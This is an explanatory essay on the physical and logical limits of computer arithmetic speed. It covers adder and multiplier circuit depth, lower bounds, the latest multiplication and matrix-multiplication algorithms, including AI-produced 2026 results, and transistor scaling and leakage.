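# Can faster hardware make machine arithmetic instantaneous? Physical limits on circuit speed, and what speed does for intelligence

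## What it would mean for calculation to become instantaneous

A digital computer does arithmetic by changing the state of physical parts. These parts were gear wheels in the first calculators, vacuum tubes in the 1940s, and since the 1950s have been transistors, tiny electrical switches. A modern chip holds billions of them. Every change of state takes some time, and a calculation takes at least as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. A clerk with pencil and paper needed several seconds to add two numbers, while a current desktop processor needs about a fifth of a billionth of a second. Some people infer from this speedup that calculation time is approaching zero. Some also expect instantaneous arithmetic to bring unlimited intelligence, or a runaway in which faster computers design still faster ones.

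Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology keeps shortening the time that each operation takes.
2. Nothing stops the shortening.
3. So the time of a calculation tends to zero.

People who accept premise 1 usually have a chart in mind like the one that Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, drew from 150 machines. The computing power that a thousand dollars could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. (What exactly rose in that chart matters a good deal, and it was not the speed of a single addition.)

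In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg estimates that the switches in present computers are about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, short of the hard limits for ordinary matter, and he expects computing to become many orders of magnitude faster. This supports continued progress but not premise 2, because the remaining room for improvement is finite.

A defender of premise 2 might reply that people have announced limits before. *The Limits of Chip Technology* (Lindsay, 1993) describes the usual course of a technology as an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid progress, and then a flattening as the technology nears its fundamental limits. The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off once the propeller tips approached the speed of sound, and jet engines then carried aircraft past that barrier. So the flattening of any one technology does little to refute premise 2. Refuting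 it requires a floor that applies to every technology, including whatever comes after silicon.

There is also an ambiguity in the premise. "Nothing stops the shortening" may mean that each generation of machines will beat the last, for ever. Or it may mean that no positive time lies beneath all the generations. Only the second claim yields the conclusion, and it is so close to the conclusion that it needs an argument of its own. Two rows of invented numbers show the difference, each giving the time of a calculation in successive generations:

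- Without a floor: 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …
- With a floor at 1: 9, 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, …

Both rows fall at every step, but the first eventually gets below any positive number, while the second never reaches 1. The mistake is easy to make because the two look alike while the floor is still far off. If the first row starts at 1,000,000 and the second at 1,000,001, they differ after ten generations by only about a tenth of one percent. A long run of past halvings is to be expected with or without a distant floor, so it cannot settle whether there is one.

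### Three readings of "instantaneous"

The conclusion can also mean several things, and it is true on one of them.

In the weakest sense, a calculation is instantaneous when it takes too little time for anyone to notice, or too little to matter for its purpose. A single addition reached this point in the 1940s. ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, added two numbers in 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to the university's *A Report on the ENIAC*. Some whole tasks are now fast enough for their purpose too. Sandberg gives the example of the airbag, whose control unit must decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could already do that in the early 1970s, and later speedups have mostly been used to make the decision more sophisticated. A car's navigation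 system was good enough once it could plan a route in under a minute or so, and further speed was only a convenience.

But a task can take a noticeable time even when each operation in it is too fast to notice. A trillion additions, each depending on the result of the one before, would take about three minutes on a current processor. They would have taken more than six years on ENIAC.

A stronger reading is that for any length of time, however short, some future machine will finish a calculation in less. This is what "tends to zero" means in mathematics. Read this way, the conclusion is a claim about physics, and any positive lower limit on calculation time would refute it.

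The strongest reading is that calculation takes zero time. This does not follow from the previous reading, since the sequence 8, 4, 2, 1, … gets as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it. Mathematicians have nevertheless explored the idea. In *Infinite time Turing machines*, Hamkins imagines that computers have sped up until we own "an infinitely fast computer". He takes its essential feature to be completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The best-known version is the Zeno machine, which does its first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. *Hypercomputation* credits the idea to Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl, who each proposed it independently in the early twentieth century. Infinitely many steps fit into a finite time only if their durations shrink toward zero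 fast enough to have a finite sum, and even then no single step takes zero time.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, concludes that computing in this way is impossible in the actual world, for reasons unrelated to engineering. An infinite series of steps has no last step, so the description of the machine either leaves its output at the end of the second undefined or adds a rule that fixes the output and leads to contradictions. In Schenkman's *The ultimate speed limit for computers*, one researcher remarks that if a theory of physics allowed infinitely fast computation, there could be a problem with the theory.

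That leaves the middle reading as the one worth testing, and testing it requires a look at where the time of a calculation goes.

### What goes into the time of one operation

Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, which a chip typically represents as a low or high voltage. A logic gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function of a few bits. For instance, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The gate delay is the short time a gate's output takes to settle after its inputs change.

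An adder is a network of such gates, in which the outputs of some are the inputs of others. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can settle at the same time, so the time an addition takes depends on the logic depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. An adder with hundreds of gates may have a logic depth of only a dozen or two.

A clock, a voltage that rises and falls at a fixed rate, keeps the parts of the processor in step. At each tick, the processor stores the results its gates have reached and passes them to the next stage. If the ticks came too fast, it would store half-finished answers, so the clock period, the time between two ticks, must be long enough for the slowest stage to finish. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. That is 5.7 billion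 ticks a second, or a clock period of about 0.175 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

Putting the parts together gives a formula:

*time of one operation = logic depth × gate delay + wire delay + time to fetch the numbers*

Wire delay is the time signals take to travel between gates. The last term is the time it takes to bring the numbers to the adder from where they are stored. The formula is a simplification, since gates differ in their delays and a processor can often fetch one pair of numbers while it adds another, but it is enough to show what the conclusion requires. No term can be negative, so the sum tends to zero only if every term does. Logic depth is a whole number, at least 1 for any operation that uses a gate, so the first term can tend to zero only if the gate delay does.

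Suppose, with invented figures, that an adder has a logic depth of 10, a gate delay of 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a wire delay of 40 picoseconds, and that the numbers are already at hand. One addition takes 140 picoseconds. If the gates were ten times faster, it would take 50 picoseconds, which is only 2.8 times faster. Even if the gates had no delay, it would still take 40 picoseconds because of the wires.

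Lindsay anticipated this problem in 1993. Wires benefit less from shrinking than transistors do, because a wire's resistance rises as its cross-section gets smaller. Lindsay also listed ten very different quantities that people report as the speed of a technology, from the frequency of a lone oscillator, through the delay of a single gate, to the time a customer waits for a solution. News of a record-breaking transistor usually concerns only one factor in one term. Measuring a gate with nothing connected to its output can make it look five or ten times faster than it would be in use, and Lindsay judged that one diode that oscillated at 712 gigahertz was of no immediate use for processors.

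The fetching term was already large on ENIAC. Its card reader took about half a second to read a punched card, and in that time the machine could do 2,500 additions one after another. Heat, which the formula leaves out, limits how often the gates on a chip can switch, and this is a large part of why clock rates stopped climbing in the mid-2000s.

### Latency, throughput and the record of addition times

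The formula gives the latency of an operation, the time from its start to its result. Latency differs from throughput, which is the number of operations a machine finishes per second, however long each one takes.

Adding machines can keep raising throughput, the number of additions finished per second, without reducing latency, the time each addition takes. ENIAC, for example, had 20 accumulators, units that each stored a ten-digit number and could add an incoming number to it, and it could move several numbers between them at once over separate sets of wires. With one pair of accumulators working, it finished 5,000 additions a second. With four pairs, it finished 20,000, but each addition still took 200 microseconds. A thousand ENIACs side by side would have finished millions of additions a second, but no single answer would have arrived sooner.

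Moravec's chart measures throughput per dollar. The economist William Nordhaus also used a rate, computations per second, as his central measure of computer power. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation, depending on the standard. The time of one addition has improved by much less. Nordhaus's baseline is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and reducing that to 0.175 nanoseconds is an improvement by a factor of about 40 billion. Reading a growth curve in computations per second as a record of addition times therefore overstates how much those times have shrunk.

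Early gains in calculating speed were modest. In a comparison that the Burroughs company published in 1909 and Nordhaus reproduces, an adding machine let a clerk do nine minutes of work in a minute and a half. Electronics brought a much larger gain. The University of Pennsylvania rated ENIAC at no less than 500 times the speed of any other computing machine in existence. Stuart, in *The ENIAC*, lists some 18,000 vacuum tubes in 40 racks and dates the machine's dedication to February 1946. Its oscillator produced a pulse every 10 microseconds, and an addition took 20 pulse times, or 200 microseconds. The machine sent the digit 7 as seven pulses down a wire, and a counter at the far end moved on one place with each pulse, so counting took up much of that time.

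A current processor adds two 64-bit whole numbers (about 19 decimal digits each) in one clock cycle if the numbers are already in the small store next to the adder. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 at the end of 2004, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz, also added two 32-bit numbers in one cycle.

| Date | Who or what adds | Time for one addition | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | A person with pencil and paper | 7 seconds | |
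| 1946 | ENIAC | 200 microseconds | 35,000 times |
| End of 2004 | Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz | 0.26 nanoseconds | 760,000 times |
| 2022 to 2026 | AMD desktop chip at 5.7 gigahertz | 0.175 nanoseconds | 1.5 times |

The time an addition takes has fallen by a factor of a little over a million since ENIAC, and by 2005 it had already fallen by a factor of 760,000. It halved between 19 and 20 times in the first 59 years, or about once every three years, and has fallen by only about a third in the 22 years since. In December 2026, TechPowerUp reported a leaker's one-line post saying that AMD's next desktop chips will pass 6 gigahertz. If the leak is right, going from 5.7 to 6 gigahertz will shorten an addition by less than a hundredth of a nanosecond.

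For latency, premise 1 describes the twentieth century far better than the twenty-first. In 1993, Lindsay forecast a 2-gigahertz processor by 2000, which was about a year too early, and expected the curve to begin to flatten after that. It did for the speed of a single addition, and the growth since has been mostly in throughput. A chip with sixteen cores, each with four adders, can finish 64 additions in one clock cycle, but a program that needs 64 additions in a row, each using the result of the last, still takes 64 cycles to do them.

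## How many steps an addition or a multiplication needs

Most of the logic depth of an adder comes from carries. Two clerks could add 8,205 and 1,573 by taking two columns each and working at the same time, because no column produces a carry. They could not split 9,999 plus 1 this way, because the first digit of the answer depends on the carry from the last column. A circuit must handle both cases, but its designers have some choice over how long the chain of dependent steps is.

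### Passing the carry from column to column

Binary addition follows the school method but uses only the digits 0 and 1. In each column, the circuit adds two input bits and the carry from the column to the right. The total is between 0 and 3, so it takes two bits to write. The sum bit stays in the column, and the carry bit moves one column left. A circuit that does this for one column is called a full adder. The full adder in the textbook chapter *Arithmetic Circuits* has seven gates and produces its sum bit after two gate delays and its carry bit after three.

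A ripple-carry adder is a row of full adders, each of which passes its carry to the next. The leftmost adder has its own two input bits from the start, but it can't finish until it receives a carry, which may have to pass through every other adder first. Even if each adder does all it can with its own bits beforehand, the carry still passes through two gates per adder. Held and Spirkl (2018), in *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two*, give the depth of this chain as 2(n − 1) for n-bit numbers, which is 126 levels of gates for 64 bits.

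Most carries stop after a few columns, so a ripple-carry adder often has the right answer long before its worst-case delay has passed. A processor with a fixed clock gains little from this. An ordinary adder doesn't signal when its answer is final, so the clock period has to cover the slowest case.

### Working out the carries in pairs

A faster adder works out what each column would do with a carry before any carry arrives. There are three cases:

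- Both input bits are 1. The column sends a carry to the left whether or not it receives one, so it *generates* a carry (G).
- Exactly one input bit is 1. The column sends a carry only if it receives one, so it *propagates* the carry (P).
- Both input bits are 0. The column never sends a carry, so it *kills* any carry it receives (K).

Two signals are enough to tell these cases apart. The generate signal is 1 if both input bits are 1, and the propagate signal is 1 if the two bits differ. All the columns can compute both signals at the same time, in one gate delay.

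Neighbouring columns then combine into a block, which has a generate signal and a propagate signal of its own:

*generate(block) = generate(left) OR (propagate(left) AND generate(right))*

*propagate(block) = propagate(left) AND propagate(right)*

The block generates a carry if its left half does, or if its left half passes on a carry that its right half generates. This rule takes three gates with a depth of two, whether it joins two blocks of two columns or two blocks of thirty-two. As with a + b + c, the grouping doesn't change the result, so a circuit can join many pairs of blocks at once.

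Parallel-prefix adders use this freedom. The design that Kogge and Stone published in 1973 first combines each column with its right-hand neighbour, then with the block that ends two columns away, then with the one that ends four away, so the blocks double in width each round. The table shows the addition 91 + 37, in which a carry starts in column 1 and runs through six more columns.

| Column | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
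|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in binary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 37 in binary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column on its own | K | P | P | P | P | P | P | G |
| After round 1 | K | P | P | P | P | P | G | G |
| After round 2 | K | P | P | P | G | G | G | G |
| After round 3 | K | G | G | G | G | G | G | G |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 2, for example, the entry for column 4 covers columns 4 to 1. Columns 4 and 3 together propagate a carry and columns 2 and 1 together generate one, so the block of four generates one. After round 3, each entry covers every column from its own down to column 1, so a G means that a carry leaves the entry's column. One more gate per column then combines the incoming carry with the column's own bits. Column 8 has two zeros and receives a carry, so its sum bit is 1, and the answer is 10000000, or 128.

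Eight columns take three rounds, 64 take six, and 1,024 take ten. In general, n columns take log₂ n rounds, which is how many times one can halve n before reaching 1. With two gates per round, the carries of a 64-bit addition take 12 levels of gates instead of 126. From the raw input bits to the last output bit, the parallel-prefix adder takes 14 levels and the ripple-carry adder takes 127. If each gate took 10 picoseconds, the additions would take 0.14 and 1.27 nanoseconds.

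The Kogge-Stone circuit is faster than the ripple-carry adder but needs more hardware. By Held and Spirkl's formulas, it uses about a thousand gates to find the carries of a 64-bit addition, while the ripple-carry adder uses 126. The Kogge-Stone circuit also needs long wires, which add delay. An earlier design by Sklansky takes the same number of rounds with fewer gates, but at 64 bits some of its gates have to drive 33 others, and a gate that drives many others is slow or needs extra circuitry to repeat its signal. In the Kogge-Stone design, no result feeds more than two gates of the next round.

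### The floor under the depth of an addition

No arrangement of gates can reduce the depth to one or two levels. In 1965, Shmuel Winograd published a lower bound on the time an addition takes. The bound comes mainly from a short counting argument based on the fan-in, the number of inputs a gate accepts.

Suppose every gate has a fan-in of at most two. A gate on the first level can depend on at most two of the circuit's input bits. A gate on the second level takes at most two first-level outputs, so it can depend on at most four input bits, and a gate on the third level can depend on at most eight. After d levels, an output can depend on at most 2ᵈ input bits. With a fan-in of f, the limit is fᵈ.

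The top bit of a sum depends on all 2n input bits. To check this for any one bit, set the rest of that number to zero and choose the other number so that the total falls just short of overflowing. Switching the bit on then tips the total over and changes the top bit of the answer, as changing 0 to 1 does in 9,999 + 0. So fᵈ must be at least 2n, which gives:

*logic depth ≥ log_f(2n)*

For 64-bit numbers and two-input gates, the bound is log₂ 128, or 7 levels. With four-input gates, it is 4 levels. A single gate with 128 inputs would need only one level, but gates with more inputs are slower, so much of the delay would remain inside the gate.

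The Kogge-Stone adder, at 14 levels, is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible depth for a 64-bit adder built from two-input gates. Held and Spirkl designed the first adders that improve on this depth while keeping the number of gates proportional to n and letting no gate drive more than two others. For very long numbers, the depth of their adders approaches log₂ n, half that of Kogge-Stone. At 64 bits, the lower-order terms in their formula still matter, so the saving is smaller or absent.

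### Numbers with spare digits

The counting argument assumes that the answer must be in ordinary binary, where every number has exactly one representation. Without this requirement, a circuit can add in constant depth.

The usual trick is the carry-save step, which turns three numbers into two with the same total. Each column has a full adder that takes one bit from each of the three numbers. The sum bits form one new number, and the carry bits, moved one column to the left, form another. Here is the step for 7 + 5 + 6:

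| Place value | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Third number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Carry bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

A carry-save step computes every column independently, so it takes three gate delays whether the numbers have 4 bits or 4 million. The resulting pair, 4 and 14, represents 18. Adding the two rows, 0100 and 1110, column by column without carrying gives the digits 1210, which stand for 8 + 2×4 + 2. In ordinary binary, 18 is 10010. A system that allows the digit 2 is called redundant because it can represent most numbers in several ways. Two numbers in this form make four rows, which two carry-save steps reduce to two, so adding them takes at most six gate delays.

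Winograd's bound does not apply here because each output digit depends on only a few nearby columns, not on all the inputs. A carry that would otherwise travel stays in its column as the digit 2.

Converting the result to ordinary digits requires logarithmic depth again. To convert the pair 4 and 14 into 18, a circuit has to add them and resolve every carry. This holds for any conversion method, because any two ordinary numbers to be added are already a carry-save pair. A circuit that converted pairs in constant depth could therefore add ordinary numbers in constant depth, which the counting argument rules out.

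Redundant digits do let a long sum pay for its carries only once. To add 1,000 numbers one after another, a parallel-prefix adder goes through 999 additions of 14 levels each, nearly 14,000 levels in all. With carry-save steps, the same sum takes 998 steps of 3 levels and one ordinary addition at the end, or about 3,000. (Both figures ignore the few extra digits that a growing total needs.)

### Multiplying by adding 64 rows

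Long multiplication in binary is mostly addition. Each digit of the second number is 0 or 1, so each row of the working, called a partial product, is either zero or a shifted copy of the first number. Two 64-bit numbers produce 64 rows of 64 bits. A circuit with 4,096 AND gates can form all of them in one gate delay.

Adding the rows one after another with a parallel-prefix adder would take 63 additions, or nearly 900 levels of gates. Multipliers use a tree of carry-save steps instead. At each level of the tree, the circuit takes the rows in groups of three and turns each group into two, and any row left over waits for the next level. The number of rows falls as follows:

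64 → 43 → 29 → 20 → 14 → 10 → 7 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2

The tree therefore has 10 levels, each up to three gates deep. The last two rows go to an ordinary adder. The product of two 64-bit numbers can have 128 bits, so this adder needs seven rounds and has a depth of 16. A multiplication takes about 1 + 30 + 16 = 47 levels of gates, a little more than three times the depth of an addition. *Arithmetic Circuits* calls this design a Wallace tree and gives its depth as proportional to log n, compared with n for a simpler array of full adders.

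Winograd's counting argument also applies to multiplication. The top bit of a 128-bit product depends on all 128 input bits, so a multiplier built from two-input gates needs at least 7 levels of gates. It may need many more, since the argument only counts inputs, but the depth cannot shrink toward zero.

### Depth and work

A multiplier has a small depth because thousands of its gates settle in parallel. Each gate counts toward a different measure, the computation's work, which is the total number of elementary operations, whether or not they run at the same time.

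Depth sets the latency when the machine has a separate part for every operation. If there are fewer parts than operations, some operations have to wait, and the latency is at least the work divided by the number of parts. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the school method takes a trillion single-digit products. No chip has a trillion multipliers, so a method that needs less work is faster for numbers of that size.

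People long thought that the school method of multiplication was the best possible. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* dates the first improvement to 1960, when a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, overturned that belief. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method uses four products of digits: 2×4, 2×1, 3×4 and 3×1. Only the sum of the middle two matters, which is 2 + 12 = 14. Karatsuba found this sum with a single product, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting the outer products, 2×4 = 8 and 3×1 = 3, leaves 14. The outer products are needed anyway, so his method uses three products instead of four.

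The same trick applies when the "digits" are long numbers, and then again to each of the three smaller products. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore triples the work, whereas the school method quadruples it, so the work grows like n^1.58 instead of n².

The next improvements came from treating a number as a list of digits. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) works through 1234 × 5678. Adding up each column of the long multiplication without carrying gives the totals 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying then takes few steps and gives 7,006,652. Computing the totals takes many more, because every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other. A Fourier transform avoids most of these multiplications. It turns each list of digits into a new list, and multiplying the matching entries of the two new lists gives the transform of the column totals. An inverse transform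 then recovers the totals. The fast Fourier transform, the standard method, takes about n log n operations for a list of n entries.

| Year | Method | Work for two n-bit numbers, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient | School method | n² |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.58 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n |
| 2007 | Fürer | n log n × K^(log\* n) |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n |
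| October 2026 | OpenAI | n (log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² |

(In Fürer's bound, K is a constant and log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any number a computer will ever store.)

Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven achieved this bound in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* by reducing multiplication to multidimensional Fourier transforms. No one had proved the other half of the conjecture, that no algorithm could do better, though most specialists believed it.

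### What AI changed in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results that one of its AI models had produced, including a multiplication algorithm that needs less than n log n work. The algorithm keeps the scheme of transform, multiply and transform back, but does less work inside the transforms. According to Vitalik, it arranges the data in a grid with many dimensions, lines up the basic mixing steps so that they happen along many dimensions together, and treats each bundle of steps as a Walsh transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform. Computing a very large batch of Walsh transforms together takes slightly less work than computing them one at a time.

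Harvey (2026), one of the few people who know the older algorithm in full detail, assessed the result two weeks later in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Harvey called the new bound "of course utterly ridiculous" because, unlike most of the other results in the release, it contradicted what experts believed. Harvey had worked hard for those two weeks, much of the time questioning an AI model about the proof, and had understood only a small part of it but found the result plausible.

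Many commentators had made fun of the tiny saving. With ε = 2⁻¹⁸², the work falls by half, constant factors aside, only when the *logarithm* of the numbers' length reaches 2 to the power 2¹⁸². Harvey nevertheless considered the improvement enormous. Fürer's celebrated 2007 improvement saved less than a factor of log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows that. Others soon increased the saving. By 12 October, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a human-verified ε of about 0.0015 and a further claim of 0.0016. Either value takes about half a percent off the n log n figure for million-bit numbers.

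By the end of November, OpenAI had proved that the Fourier transform of N samples can be computed in about N times the square root of log N operations, and that no method can use fewer. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the model behind the theorem. A circuit starts from the samples, and each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available, with any weights. The theorem counts the gates. For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so the best conceivable saving over the fast Fourier transform is a factor of four to five. Even this estimate ignores constant factors, which the proof leaves open, and the model leaves out moving data, which takes much of the time in practice.

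The same release settled how much work it takes to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each of the n² entries in the product of two n × n matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. This takes n multiplications per entry, so the obvious method takes n³. In 1969, Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the work for large matrices to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

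By August 2026, the best upper bound on the exponent was about 2.371. In October, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that this first argument showed that fast methods exist without giving one, and that it identified "no competitive finite matrix size". Within weeks, mathematicians supplied much of what was missing. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit recursive algorithm that uses whole-number arithmetic and gets as close to the exponent 9/4 as one likes. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

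On 24 November, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also a lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, was more shocked by the proof than by the value, as *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* explains. Aaronson had never expected that proving ω exceeds 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

The proof, which Maier (2026) outlines in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would reduce the resources the network needs below the minimum set by a separate theorem.

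The theorem holds for arithmetic circuits, in which each gate adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two whole values exactly. To multiply two n × n matrices, such a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this is about 3 million, while the obvious method uses about a billion. The bound is weak for small matrices. For 2 × 2 matrices it guarantees only three multiplications, while Strassen used seven.

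Arithmetic circuits exclude methods that use the individual bits of the numbers. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes that nobody has proved a similar bound for Boolean circuits, which are made of AND and OR gates. He reports that most people expect the bound to hold there too, but expect the proof to take a long time.

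None of this raises the minimum latency much if hardware is unlimited. With a billion multipliers, a machine could form all the products for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices at once and then add them in pairs over ten rounds, finishing in eleven arithmetic steps. A machine with only 10,000 multipliers would need at least about 300 rounds, however good its algorithm is, because it must do at least 3 million multiplications.

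### Why the 64-bit multiplier stays as it is

A growth rate such as n log n leaves out constant factors and describes what happens as n becomes very large. The constants can be so big that the method with the slower growth rate is never faster for any number that fits in the universe. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic. Henry (2025) puts the scale at which Harvey and van der Hoeven's method becomes worthwhile at more than 2 to the power 1729¹², an exponent with 39 digits. Vitalik also counts most of the 2026 algorithms as galactic.

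In practice, people choose a multiplication method according to the length of the numbers. The standard software library for very long numbers uses a version of Schönhage and Strassen's algorithm, but Communications of the ACM reports that it uses other methods, including Karatsuba's, for numbers shorter than a few hundred thousand digits. Karatsuba's method is slower than the school method on short numbers. Henry estimates that it becomes faster at around 10⁹⁶, a number of about 320 bits, which is five times the length that a 64-bit multiplier handles.

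Karatsuba's trick, applied all the way down to single bits, would cut the 4,096 one-bit products of a 64-bit multiplication to a little over 700. But each use of the trick adds two additions before the products and several additions and subtractions after them. These take extra gates and lie on the critical path, so the circuit would compute fewer products but probably finish later. Designers have little reason to save a few thousand gates on a chip with billions of transistors if doing so increases latency.

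Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results and did not expect anyone to deploy the new Fourier transform soon. But he thought that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful, since the ideas behind a useless algorithm often turn up later in a useful one. That may well happen for very long numbers or large matrices, where the amount of work limits speed.

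An AI model broke the n log n limit for multiplication, but no algorithm can bring a 64-bit addition below seven levels of two-input gates. The n log n limit was a conjecture that experts believed for half a century, and the main evidence for it was that many clever people had failed to do better. The seven-level limit has a proof of a few lines, which covers every circuit of two-input gates that produces an ordinary binary sum. Existing adders need only about 14 levels, so better circuit design can at most halve the time that the gates take, and any larger gain has to come from the gates themselves.

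## How fast a circuit can switch, and why clock rates stopped rising

A logic gate takes time to settle because it has to move electric charge. Its output is a small metal wire connected to the inputs of the next gates, which respond to the wire's voltage. To change the output from 0 to 1, a transistor lets current flow onto the wire until the voltage is high enough to count as a 1. To change it back, another transistor drains the charge away. Most of the gate's delay is the time it takes to charge or drain the wire.

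### Charge, voltage and current

The time depends on three quantities. The capacitance C is the amount of charge that raises the voltage of the output, and of everything connected to it, by one volt. The voltage V is how far the output has to rise. The current I is how much charge the transistor delivers per second. The total charge is C × V, so:

*gate delay ≈ C × V / I*

In the 2020 chip industry roadmap from the IEEE, an engineers' association, the intrinsic delay of a transistor is CV/I, or capacitance times voltage divided by current. In round figures, a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), a voltage of one volt and a current of a tenth of a milliamp give a delay of 10 picoseconds, during which the transistor moves about 6,000 electrons.

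It is hard to improve one of the three quantities without making another worse. A wider transistor delivers more current, but it also puts a heavier load on the gate before it, which slows that gate and cancels part of the time saved. A lower voltage reduces the charge that has to move, but it also reduces the current.

A gate's delay also depends on how many other gates it drives. To compare technologies fairly, engineers use the delay of an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, when it drives four copies of itself. This measure is less misleading than the speed of a gate with nothing connected to its output, the kind of figure Lindsay warned about.

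### Why smaller transistors used to be faster and cooler

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that a transistor improves in nearly every respect if engineers shrink all its dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Chipmakers scaled transistors this way for about three decades. According to *The Future of Microprocessors*, which draws mainly on Intel data, they reduced the dimensions by 30 percent about every two years.

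Under Dennard's rules, capacitance, voltage and current each fall to 0.7 times their previous value. The new gate delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7 times the old one, and two generations halve it.

The energy falls even faster. Charging an output and draining it again turns about CV² of energy into heat, and this falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 times its old value. Twice as many gates fit on each square millimetre, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so the heat per square millimetre is 2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 0.95 times what it was. A chip of the same size could therefore have twice as many gates and a 40 percent faster clock without running hotter. *The Future of Microprocessors* calls this "almost too good to be true".

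All of this depended on lowering the voltage. The table compares one generation of shrinking under Dennard's rules with one in which the voltage stays the same and the clock rate still rises.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by 30 percent | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each part | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Capacitance of a gate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Gates per square millimetre | 2 | 2 |
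| Clock rate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Heat per square millimetre | about 1 | about 2 |

At a fixed voltage, five generations would increase the heat a chip produces per unit area about 32 times. Chipmakers kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for compatibility, while chips were still cool enough to allow it. They then lowered the voltage until the early 2000s, when they reached a limit unrelated to compatibility.

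### Leakage

A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. The voltage on a control terminal raises or lowers an energy barrier between the transistor's two ends. The threshold voltage measures the height of this barrier when the transistor is off. Electrons in a warm material have different energies, so a few always have enough to cross.

Leakage rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council study for the US government, gives the rule of thumb that each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. Three successive reductions of 30 percent would bring the threshold down to about 270 millivolts and multiply leakage by more than 100,000, on a chip that also has eight times as many transistors in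 the same area.

Lowering only the supply voltage, and not the threshold, would have made the gates slow, because the current a transistor delivers is roughly proportional to the difference between the two. As the supply voltage approaches the threshold, the current in CV/I shrinks. Once the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage nearly stopped too. By 2010 it was stuck at about one volt, according to *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (Physics Today, 2010).

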